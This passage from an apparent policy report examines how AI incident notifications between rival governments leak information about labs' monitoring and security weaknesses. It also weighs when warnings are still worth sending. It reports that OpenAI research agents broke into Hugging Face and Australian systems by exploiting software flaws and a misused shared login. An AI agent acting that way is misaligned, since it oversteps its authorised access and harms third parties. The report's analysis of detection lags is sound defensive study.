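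OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, but there was no outward sign that the company knew. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. An observer could reasonably have inferred, wrongly, that OpenAI was unaware of the breach. Altman himself may not have known, in which case his silence was evidence about communication within OpenAI.

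A sender's behaviour sometimes indicates whether it was unaware of a problem or knew and hadn't disclosed it. OpenAI's innocent enquiry to Hugging Face on 17 July suggested that it didn't know. A sender that fixes a weakness, withdraws a model or halts a type of test shortly before a victim complains probably did know. Usually, though, the rival has to wait for a leak or a report that gives the date of discovery.

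### What legal deadlines do to timing

When a sender can report whenever it likes, the date of the report depends on how fast it detected the incident, how long it investigated and how reluctant it was to report. A legal deadline limits the delay from the last two. Under the EU Code of Practice, the first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

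All of these count from when the company learns of the incident, so the date of a report narrows down the date of discovery. Suppose that a rival knows from a victim's logs that an intrusion began on 1 March, and the notification arrives 40 days later:

| Rule the sender follows | Possible detection lag |
|---|---|
| No deadline | 0 to 40 days |
| Report within 15 days | 25 to 40 days |
| Report within 72 hours | 37 to 40 days |

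The shorter the deadline, the more accurately the rival can calculate how long the sender's monitoring took to detect the incident. If the sender habitually files on the last permitted day, the rival can work out the exact date of detection. Under the European scheme, a report that arrives within two days also suggests that the company thought critical infrastructure was at stake, even if the text is vague. A government that passed on such reports as soon as it received them would pass on these clues too.

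A deadline also removes some information. Under a voluntary system, a company that reports within hours signals that it is worried, and one that waits a month signals that it is reluctant or disorganised. If everyone must report within 72 hours, a prompt report shows only that the company obeys the law. Deadlines also cannot reveal or improve how well companies detect incidents. A company with no monitoring would comply fully, because the deadline starts only when a company detects an incident.

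Australian officials tried to use OpenAI's published timetable to find out whether the company was about to make the Medicare breach public. OpenAI's framework for misbehaving models promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, with no fixed limit for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. On 18 September, an employee of the minister responsible for Services Australia quoted those two limits in an email and asked which category the breach fell into. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish without mutual agreement. The breach probably fell into neither category, since Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting third parties go on the "Slow Track", which has no fixed limit.

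Few of the incidents of 2026 would have triggered the legal reporting deadlines. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that New York and Illinois share California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. They also list what the short summary required by these laws would leave out: how the company detected the breach, how long that took, whether it had seen similar behaviour before and how soon it told those affected. OpenAI voluntarily answered nearly all of these questions in public in August. So far, companies have chosen to reveal much more about their monitoring than the law has required.

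### Reconnaissance flights

States have gone to great effort to collect this kind of information about each other. During the Cold War, American and British aircraft flew along the borders of the Soviet Union, and sometimes across them, partly to make its air defences react. The crews recorded which radars switched on, where they were and how long fighters took to appear. Planners used the results to find gaps in the radar network that bombers could fly through. In the spring of 1956, American crews flew 156 such missions from Thule in Greenland over the Soviet Arctic in about seven weeks, and found it thinly defended.

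The flights led to deaths and diplomatic crises. In July 1960 a Soviet fighter shot down an American RB-47 over the Barents Sea, killing four of its six crew. The US National Security Agency counts more than forty American reconnaissance aircraft shot down between 1945 and 1977. Governments that kept flying after such losses evidently placed great value on knowing what the other side could see and how fast it reacted.

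Flight crews probing radar defenses also had trouble interpreting silence. If no radar responded, the crew might have found a gap, or the defenders might have been disciplined enough to leave the set switched off. Repeated flights along the same route could help settle the question. A rival reading an incident report gets one observation of an event that it did not choose and cannot repeat.

The comparison is a weaker guide to how useful an AI incident report is to a rival. Bomber crews needed to know where the gaps were to survive, while a rival would use knowledge of a laboratory's monitoring mainly to steal models or research without being caught. The rival can also probe the laboratory's network directly and watch for a reaction, which is closer to what the aircraft did. A report saves it some of that trouble and risk.

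### How long the findings last

The best argument against worrying about this kind of leakage is that the findings soon go out of date. OpenAI has blocked live internet access in the research environments that its agents used in Australia, extended its monitoring and introduced the 30-minute targets. It claims that its current system would have paged staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, a rival's plans based on the detection lags of June and July would already be out of date.

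However, OpenAI's claims concern incidents it had already studied, and a monitor tends to do better on those than on new ones. The company says it got better at finding this behaviour in old records "with the benefit of hindsight". A rival should assume that coverage has improved, but not that it is now as good as these two cases suggest.

The human part of the response has changed more slowly than the software. By 12 August OpenAI had been through a company-wide emergency, apologised for it and explained it to a security conference. It had told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it understood their role. It then took 29 days to tell Australia, which it did by writing to a public mailbox. The monitoring review had worked, but OpenAI still had no good routine for telling a foreign government what the review had found. The company now promises to inform governments quickly and directly,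 but this won't be tested until the next incident.

Habits can change fast after a scandal, and Australia has since set up a taskforce to review how it handles such warnings, but staffing takes months to build up. People on call at a laboratory that tests hacking skills will also go on receiving alarms that turn out to be part of a test, so they will still be tempted to let a run continue, whatever the rules.

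A government's knowledge of its own companies probably changes slowest of all, because it depends on laws and trust. In September, OpenAI was still working on proposals for how it might report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express. The White House accord includes no publicly known duty to report incidents. A rival can infer that Washington may learn of an accident at an American laboratory late, or from the press. If Beijing asked about an intrusion by American agents and American officials said they knew nothing about it, Beijing would have some reason to believe them, given the record of 2026.

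## What a report reveals about security weaknesses

A rival can use what it learns about a weakness until the sender removes that weakness. A company can often fix a single software flaw within days, but it may need months to redesign a system and years to change how its staff work.

### Flaws, design choices and habits

A software flaw is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit. Once the maker has issued a fix and a target has installed it, attackers can no longer use the flaw against that target. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, compare flaws to raspberries because "they go bad fast". An intelligence service that relies on software flaws therefore needs a steady supply of new ones.

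A design choice is a decision about how the parts of a system fit together, such as letting many programs share one login or relying on one supplier for something every team needs. An organisational habit is a routine that staff follow without deciding each time, such as how long they keep records or whether they stop a test when an alarm goes off.

The Hugging Face case involved all of these. The internal server that OpenAI's agents took over in June ran Artifactory, a JFrog product that supplied the agents with software packages. According to OpenAI, the agents got in through a previously unknown flaw. By 6 July, a day after finding the break-in, staff had blocked the vulnerable parts of the product and reported the flaw to JFrog. They also stopped giving new research projects a login shared by many projects, which agents had been misusing since at least 13 May. But OpenAI kept using Artifactory,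 and from 8 July agents exploited a different flaw in it.

| Kind of weakness | How long it tends to last | Fields that expose it | Example at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Days or weeks, until users install the patch | Root cause, if it names the product, its version or the flaw's public reference number | The flaw that OpenAI reported to JFrog on 6 July |
| Design choice | Months | Chain of events; systems involved; the remedy | One login for many research projects; dependence on one supplier's product |
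| Organisational habit | Years | Dates of detection and response; related patterns and near misses; planned improvements | Letting a hacking test continue after an alarm |

A report that names a flaw usually also names a supplier, and the supplier's name remains useful to rivals after the flaw is fixed. The June flaw has been patched, but it is now public that a leading AI laboratory used Artifactory in its research systems and that agents found more than one way to attack it. A rival could examine Artifactory for further flaws and look for other laboratories that use it.

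The planned improvements in a report reveal just as much about habits. OpenAI's plan includes centralising its incident response, which suggests that responsibility had been spread across teams. Gaps in a report can reveal habits too. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, warns that companies commonly delete their logs after 90 days, while some spies stay hidden for nearly 400 (Kutscher, 2026). A company that can't establish how an intruder got in may have deleted the evidence. Until the company keeps its logs for longer, a patient attacker can expect it to delete the evidence again.

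Some rough arithmetic shows how much these lifetimes matter. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that the median time organisations take to patch flaws known to be under attack has risen from 32 days, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026). If half of all affected organisations patch within 32 days and the rest continue at the same pace, the flaw has a half-life of 32 days:

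share still vulnerable = 0.5 ^ (days since the patch ÷ half-life)

The table applies the formula to all three kinds. The half-lives for design choices and habits are invented, and both start when the company first learns of the problem.

| Weakness | Half-life | Share left after 60 days | Share left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 32 days | 27% | Under 0.1% |
| Design choice | 180 days | 79% | 25% |
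| Organisational habit | 3 years | 96% | 79% |

The company that writes the report is likely to do better than these averages, because the incident has just given it a reason to fix the problem. OpenAI, for example, dropped the shared login in a day. Other companies in the same country may have the same weakness without knowing it, so the report can help attackers more against them than against the company that wrote it.

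### From disclosure to attack

Security researchers have long known that announcing a fix helps attackers find the flaw. In 2008, David Brumley and colleagues automatically generated attacks from patches for five Microsoft programs. Releasing a patch therefore put anyone slow to install it in more danger.

Attackers now often don't need the hint. Kutscher estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw in 2025 was −7 days, meaning that on average attacks began a week before the patch was available. The mean alone can't establish Kutscher's conclusion that exploitation before a patch has become routine, because a few very early attacks can make the mean negative. In a hypothetical case where attackers first used nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean would also be −7 days.

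Most flaws never lead to a known attack. The security company Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024 and 7 in 2022. Those 146 were 0.8% of the serious flaws disclosed that year, which implies a total of roughly 18,000. Rapid7 (2026) also reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of flaws under attack fell.

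The 0.8% is little comfort to a sender because, unlike an ordinary flaw, a flaw in an incident report has already been successfully exploited by a person or an agent against a real target.

None of these figures shows how many attacks a disclosure caused. Attackers who strike after publication may have found the flaw independently, and investigators may be getting better at noticing exploitation. Mandiant and Rapid7 also sell protection against such attacks. But the figures do support the narrower conclusion that defenders have little time between a flaw becoming known and someone exploiting it. Many are still unprotected by then. Verizon's study found that patching has slowed and that exploited flaws now start 31% of breaches.

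Capable AI agents could make a vague report more dangerous. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's engineers, who thought the agents stood out for how quickly they could test possible routes and replace the ones that failed. A state with similar agents could follow up a hint such as "a flaw in the package server" with little effort. But it could also use them to find flaws without a hint, which would make the report less useful to it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

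### China's rule on reporting software flaws

The best evidence that governments use incoming reports for intelligence comes from China. In July 2021 three Chinese government bodies issued a regulation, effective that September, requiring companies that do business in China to report software flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. In practice, the ministry therefore learns of most flaws while attackers can still exploit them.

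Cary and Del Rosso traced where the reports go next. The regulation requires the ministry to share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre. CNCERT/CC runs its own database of flaws and gives its partner organisations access. Those partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and a military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem.

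Cary and Del Rosso also cite Microsoft, which reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days, flaws that the maker has not yet fixed. Microsoft called the increase a "likely" result of the new rule.

There are several reasons to be cautious about that link:

- Microsoft had less than a year of data, as Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge.
- The security ministry has other sources of flaws. Since 2016 it has expanded a programme of private suppliers from 15 companies to 151. Under the programme's rules, they must together provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones.
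- In 2017 China stopped its experts from travelling to foreign hacking contests, where they had been revealing valuable flaws. This too would have left more of them for Chinese agencies to use.
- Cary and Del Rosso show that intelligence officers can get access to the reports, but not that hackers used a particular flaw that a company had reported under the rule. The ministry's platform is open only to Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number, so outsiders can't see what happens inside it.

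An older database provides more direct evidence. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found statistical signs that the security ministry had delayed publishing serious flaws while its hackers used them. Soon afterwards, the ministry removed the database's historical data from its website.

Chinese authorities also appear to punish companies that report flaws in the wrong order. In late November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs, and privately told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. A month later, China's industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because it had not told the ministry directly and promptly, according to the Atlantic Council. The law firm Linklaters warns that an American company's Chinese subsidiary risks a fine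 if it fails to report a flaw, while the parent company could face prosecution if sharing the flaw breaches US export rules.

This evidence concerns reports that companies must file by law, so it doesn't show what Beijing would do with an AI notification from Washington. But an American official drafting one should assume that technical details about an unpatched flaw could reach Chinese intelligence within days, even if the Chinese official who receives them passes them on only for defence. Chinese officials have reason to make the same assumption about Washington, since the US National Security Agency also collects flaws and keeps some of them secret.

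### Europe's 24-hour reporting duty

The European Union has faced a similar problem among allies. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Makers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident or flaw and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must then send a final report, which for a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

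Markovic (2026) explains in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the reports go through one platform to a national computer security team. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the platform and normally sees each report at the same time as the national team. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the national team then passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. The form has fields for the flaw's public reference number, its severity, the general nature of the attack and the malicious actor.

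In a letter of 3 October 2023, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), a group of experts asked the EU to delete or rewrite the duty while the law was still a proposal. The EFF, a digital-rights group that joined them, counted 56 experts. The signatories objected that dozens of government agencies would receive a live list of unfixed flaws, which some agencies might use for espionage and hackers would have a strong reason to steal. They added that a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that it exists.

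The theft had a precedent. The WannaCry worm, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, spread with the help of a tool stolen from the National Security Agency.

The signatories wanted the EU to ban agencies from using reported flaws for intelligence or offensive purposes. They also proposed that makers report a flaw only after releasing a fix, and within 72 hours of doing so, and that good-faith security research be exempt.

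The EU kept the 24-hour deadline but limited what the reports reveal. A flaw that nobody has maliciously exploited need not be reported, and an early warning about a flaw need only list the EU countries where the product is available, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*. A national team may also delay passing a notification on. The European Commission acknowledged in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) that in rare cases a notification could contain enough information for even an unskilled attacker to exploit the flaw without further research, so it allows a delay in such cases until a patch or other protection is available.

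A team may also withhold a notification from a particular country if it has good reason to doubt that country's ability to keep the information secret, for example because of a recent breach or outdated software. EU members share laws, courts and many intelligence relationships, yet still thought they needed this option. Governments that regard each other as rivals have much more reason to worry. The delegated regulation covers when teams may share reports, but not what a government may do with the reports it receives.

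Supporters of the 24-hour duty have a good reply to the experts. At least one attacker already knows about an actively exploited flaw, so staying quiet until a patch arrives protects that attacker as well as the users. Kutscher's estimate suggests that the wait for a patch is now often significant. The reply is less convincing about intelligence services, because if the original attacker is a single criminal gang, early reporting may reveal the flaw to many governments that did not know about it.

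There is very little experience yet to settle the argument. ENISA's guidance of 15 October doesn't include the number of reports ENISA has received, and the agency's first report on trends isn't due until September 2028. The guidance shows that the platform was still incomplete, with an English-only interface and no way to submit voluntary reports.

The law also has a gap for AI incidents. A maker must report a flaw if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited it without the system owner's permission. OpenAI's agents exploited Artifactory without permission, but it is unclear whether an agent trying to pass a test counts as malicious. If it doesn't, JFrog would have to report a similar case today only if it qualified as a severe incident.

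### The US securities rule

In March 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, proposed that they publicly disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was material, meaning important to investors. A company would also have had to say whether the incident was continuing, whether it had fixed the problem and whether the intruders had taken or altered data.

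Companies objected that this would help attackers, including any still inside the network. The SEC had never intended to demand detailed technical descriptions, but in July 2023 it narrowed the requirements, keeping the four-day deadline and dropping the items about continuing incidents, repairs and compromised data. It also specified that companies need not disclose technical information about their response, systems or potential vulnerabilities in enough detail to impede their response. A company must still describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope, timing and impact, unless the US Attorney General finds that publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

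Criminals have since used the disclosure deadline against their victims. In November 2023, shortly before the new duty took effect, a ransomware gang tried to pressure the software company MeridianLink into paying by complaining to the SEC that it had failed to disclose the gang's attack. In May 2025 several American banking associations asked the SEC to repeal the duty, arguing in part that criminals were exploiting it for extortion.

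This is evidence that attackers read and use disclosure rules, but we can learn little from it about whether leaving out technical detail has prevented attacks. Attacks that never happened leave no record, and companies that file vague reports may also have better lawyers or better security. Intruders can learn that a company has noticed something even from a filing with no technical detail.

### Shared suppliers

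Naming a weak product can expose the sender, but it can also protect the rival, because companies in competing countries often run the same software. For example, when the Alibaba researcher told Apache about the Log4j flaw, the resulting patch protected both American and Chinese systems. Suppliers of online software are another shared weakness. Kutscher describes intruders who break into one supplier, steal the keys it holds and use them to take data from its customers, who may be in many countries. A government that warned its rival about such a supplier could prevent harm to both countries.

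How much the rival benefits depends on how much software the two countries share, and the overlap may be uneven. One of the Chinese ministry's databases covers Chinese-made products for government use. The more Beijing's agencies rely on those products, the less they need warnings about American ones to defend themselves, and the value of such warnings to them would increasingly be for attack. China also does not always send warnings in return. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it reported its own flaws to the ministry but received no reports of flaws that others had found in its products. At the same time, reports from researchers in China fell sharply.

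Telling the supplier first avoids some of this trade-off, since the supplier can repair the product for every customer without either government learning how to attack it. OpenAI told JFrog about the June flaw on 6 July, 15 days before it publicly admitted its agents' role in the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Willison, by 28 July JFrog had published a new version's release notes, which credited OpenAI staff with reporting eight flaws. From then on, a warning to any government could have been just an instruction to install the new version. Anyone who delayed was still at risk, and attackers could tell from the notes that older versions were worth examining.

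A supplier may not be able to keep a flaw secret until it has a patch. If it does business in China, China's 2021 regulation may require it to tell the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about the flaw. If it sells in Europe and attackers are already using the flaw, it must send an early warning there within 24 hours. An American company that tells its supplier first, partly to keep the details from Beijing, may therefore trigger the report that gives Beijing those details.

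## What a rival gains, and when a warning is still worth sending

A rival can use what it learns from an AI incident report in ways that seriously harm the sender, but some uses leave both countries better off. A sender that treats everything the rival learns as a loss will therefore send too few warnings.

### What each kind of knowledge is good for

| What the rival learns | What it can do | Who gains or loses |
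|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Redirect its research, race faster, or change its demands in negotiations | Mostly the sender loses; both lose if racing makes accidents likelier |
| Scale of use | Judge how much work the sender gets from its models and plan its own spending on chips | The sender loses a little |
| Monitoring and speed of response | Choose when and where to steal or attack | The sender loses |
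| Security weaknesses | Attack the sender, or fix the same weakness at home | The sender loses from an attack; the rival's repairs cost it little |
| Cause and intent | Conclude that no government ordered the incident | Both gain |

A laboratory spends much of its budget finding out which ideas fail, so a hint about what worked is valuable. A Chinese laboratory short of chips could use its computing for the kind of training that OpenAI described for its research model. OpenAI would lose some of its lead, but its systems would be no less safe.

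OpenAI watched its research less closely than its products, so a thief who had read its report would probably try the research systems first. Statements meant to protect AI assets can also attract attention. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that Washington could signal that AI assets are valuable and vulnerable by publicly designating them as strategic targets.

Governments also fear that rivals and allies will bargain harder once they learn of a weakness. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a 1932 memorandum in which the British Admiralty admitted that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level". Britain could tolerate the shortage only while other countries did not know about it. Ministers especially worried that France, an ally, might realise Britain could not keep its promise to defend it.

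Beijing has a similar reason to say little about its AI incidents. On 20 November Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Chinese officials reported an intrusion by a capable Chinese agent, they would give Washington another argument for restricting chips.

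Reassurance is the main gain that both sides share. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to trample them. It argues that such commitments might keep adversaries who are worried but still unsure from starting a preventive war. An incident report can offer a little reassurance if it gives the rival good evidence that an intrusion was an accident and that the sender is trying to stop it.

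### Coe and Vaynman's model

Coe and Vaynman argue that states keep arming, even when an agreement to stop would save them all money, because an agreement needs monitoring, and monitors see more than whether a state is keeping its promise.

Their model has two states, one that may arm and one that watches it. Each round goes as follows:

1. The watching state either acts against the other, for example by going to war or building up its own forces, or makes a peaceful offer on whatever they dispute.
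2. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to pay for an effort to arm, which has a fixed chance of succeeding in each round.
4. If the effort succeeds, the watching state finds out at once. If it fails, the watching state may or may not detect it, and is more likely to if the other state is open.

A state that has newly armed can demand better terms. An arms control deal gives the other state better terms in advance, in return for not arming. Leaving out the small discount that the model applies to future rounds, the arming state will keep the deal if:

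chance of discovery × value of the deal ≥ chance of success × gain from new weapons − cost of trying

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an effort to arm has a 10% chance of success, new weapons would be worth 30 and trying costs 1. The expected net gain from trying is then 0.1 × 30 − 1 = 2. If the deal is worth 4, the chance of discovery must be at least 50% to deter the attempt. Successful efforts are always discovered, which accounts for 10 percentage points. To make up the other 40, the watching state must detect at least 44% of failed efforts. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

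They also set a maximum, the security requirement. The watching state must not learn so much that it would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. If it would learn that much only once inspections detected 70% of failed efforts, any detection rate between 44% and 70% would work. If it would learn that much at 30%, below the 44% minimum, no rate would work, and the two states would go without a deal.

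Some agreements don't require openness. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required intrusive inspections.

Before the 2003 war, the Iraqi office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors at the sites that mattered most to Saddam's safety, and senior American officials took this as proof of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting Saddam. That is hard to establish, since Washington was already supporting attempts to overthrow him and might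 not have stopped. The case better supports the narrower point that a government with an innocent reason for secrecy can look guilty.

### What changes with a single notification

A state that notifies a rival of an incident makes no promise that the rival has to verify. The rival needs only enough information to believe the warning and act on it, so the state can usually disclose much less than an arms treaty would require.

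The sender also chooses what to include, whereas inspectors can look for things that a government would rather hide. This makes a notification safer to give but harder to believe, and a rival that doubts it may ask for the details the sender left out. Coe and Vaynman list voluntary reporting as one form of openness and note that it "may enable unintended inferences about undisclosed information". In their model a state can end its openness before it breaks a deal, but a state that stops sending notifications can't take back what it has already disclosed.

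One of the model's assumptions fits AI incidents badly. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring can never help the monitored state, because that state would already have disclosed anything to its advantage. But a government may have evidence that an incident was an accident and not want to publish it, perhaps because the company involved fears lawsuits or the investigation is unfinished. A private notification lets the government share that evidence with only the rival, which benefits both states.

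### A rule for deciding

A sender can compare the main effects of a warning in a single line:

send if harm avoided + misreading avoided > cost of leakage

Harm avoided is the damage the warning is likely to prevent. Misreading avoided is how much the warning lowers the chance that the rival mistakes the incident for an attack, multiplied by the damage that mistake would cause.

In this invented example, an agent from the sender's laboratory is loose in a hospital network in the rival's country. A warning would cut the chance of $400 million in damage by 10 percentage points, which is worth $40 million. It would also cut the chance of retaliation, which would cost $2 billion, from 3% to 1%, which is worth another $40 million. If the information leaked by the warning would cost the sender $60 million, sending it would still leave the sender $20 million ahead.

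The other rows of the table change the circumstances (invented figures, in millions of dollars):

| Situation | Harm avoided | Misreading avoided | Cost of leakage | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion under way, rival unaware | 40 | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Intrusion under way, hospital already has the logs | 10 | 40 | 15 | +35 |
| First case, but the sender waits a day | 10 | 30 | 60 | −20 |
| Intrusion ended a month ago without damage, rival unaware | 0 | 10 | 60 | −50 |

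A warning reveals less when the rival already knows more about the incident, but it may also prevent less damage. A hospital with good logs, for example, is already responding. The warning can still prevent a misreading, because logs record what an agent did but may not show who was running it or why. A warning can therefore be most worthwhile when the rival knows nearly everything except who was responsible and whether the intrusion was deliberate.

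In an urgent case, a state may lose more by delaying a warning than by revealing sensitive information in it. The warning may no longer be worth sending by the time officials are sure what to disclose.

The result depends on the estimates. In the first case, if the warning would cut the chance of retaliation by half a percentage point instead of two, the balance falls to −$10 million. Nobody has a record of AI incidents between rival states from which to estimate that reduction. The risk is still plausible. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, writes that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

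The example counts damage to the rival's hospital in full, but a government that counted it at half would only break even. The rule also covers only one incident at a time, so a government might still send the month-old warning if it expected the rival to start sending warnings in return and valued those warnings at more than $50 million.

Officials may also confuse embarrassment with danger. The Soviet Union long resisted on-site inspections in the talks on intermediate-range missiles. According to Coe and Vaynman, its political leaders eventually decided that the military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. Inspections might embarrass the generals but would barely affect the military balance. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987. A company advising its government on what a notification would leak has the same temptation to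 exaggerate the danger.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A misreading would do far more harm if governments were prepared to sabotage each other's AI projects, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect them to be. They write about superintelligence, which they define more narrowly than the White House does, as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of such AI, they expect its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. They think this threat could keep the peace, because no state would make the attempt knowing how its rivals would respond. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

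The argument relies on rivals having reason to act whether the project succeeds or fails. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* summarises it by saying that a state would endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI and threaten the survival of its peers if it kept control.

Jason Ross Arnold replied in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals cannot see each other's progress well enough for deterrence. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better training method may matter as much and leave little to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many American officials in January 2025, partly because the Chinese company had improved its algorithms and needed much less infrastructure than its competitors. Progress may also come too fast for analysts to follow, or happen at many laboratories at once. A government could therefore sabotage a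 harmless project, or miss a dangerous one until it was too late. Spying on a laboratory to measure its progress is also hard to distinguish from stealing its work.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that MAIM gives governments a reason to accept verification, which would improve visibility. They also cite projections that automated AI research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond.

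The reply is fair about where the problem comes from, but it is weaker as a defence of the policy, because a government committed to sabotage will do more damage when it misjudges a rival than one that is not. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that any such deterrence will be temporary as hardware and algorithms improve, and concludes that both deterrence and racing raise the risk of escalation.

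Incident reports could supply some of the evidence that Arnold says is missing. A satellite can't show that a laboratory has made a much better model without making a bigger one, but a reader of OpenAI's August report could learn that. A prompt report could also stop a government that expected sabotage from retaliating if it mistook a runaway agent in one of its data centres for the start of a campaign. A saboteur would offer the same explanation, so the sender would need to include something that the rival could check.

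But some reports would alarm the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja name fully autonomous AI research as an activity that would justify sabotage. A rival that received an honest account of an accident during such research would learn that the sender was doing it and had lost control of at least part of it.

A rival's reaction to a report would depend on how worried it already was. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival would resort to sabotage if it thought there was a 30% chance that the sender was close to superintelligence. A report that is three times as likely if the sender is close as if it isn't would raise a calm rival's estimate from 5% to 14%, but it would raise a nervous rival's from 20% to 43%, enough to prompt sabotage. Reports are therefore more likely to steady relations if governments start exchanging them early, while neither side is near the point of acting. They would also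 do more good if both sides sent them, so that neither was much better informed than the other.

### The argument over the US-China channel

American reluctance to share information mostly concerns technology in general. VOA reports that President Trump doesn't want the United States to share its lead with China. In September he was wary of new guardrails for the same reason, although he agreed to the channel. That month three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, probably with Beijing's knowledge, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called it groundless. Officials who believe the accusation will expect Chinese companies to exploit any technical detail in a notification.

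Chinese state media have claimed that Washington conflates AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told The Straits Times that China sees America's "zero sum" approach as the main problem, though he still expects the two countries to cooperate on some common interests.

One response is to keep the most valuable subjects out of the talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical best practices that leaves out export controls, policy on open-source models and access to American models.

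In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy call a narrow channel for incidents "among the lowest-cost instruments" that either government has. They want it to be voluntary, with no obligation to disclose anything, and to run between civilian agencies. It would carry only factual, technical information about shared risks such as malfunctions and theft by criminals. They acknowledge that China might demand concessions for taking part, and think the best safeguard is for both governments to feel about equally at risk. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University similarly told The Straits Times that the two sides need to recognise shared vulnerabilities but don't need to trust each other first.

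The most revealing parts of a report, the chain of events and the root cause, are technical facts, so limiting the channel to technical facts protects the sender less than it seems to. Elmgren and Koh also exclude attribution, or who was responsible. That would keep accusations out, but the sender would need an exception to say "this agent is ours", which is often the most useful thing it could tell a worried rival.

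A channel that is easy to set up may also do little good. Chinese officials did not answer calls on the existing hotline after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the separate defence line need 48 hours' notice. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thinks an AI alert system is easily within reach but questions whether the two governments would use it effectively. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes regular meetings as well, because earlier dialogues between the two countries have lasted when they met regularly, stayed narrow and were useful to both. It also proposes joint reviews after incidents, which would probably reveal more than the first warning because the rival could ask questions.

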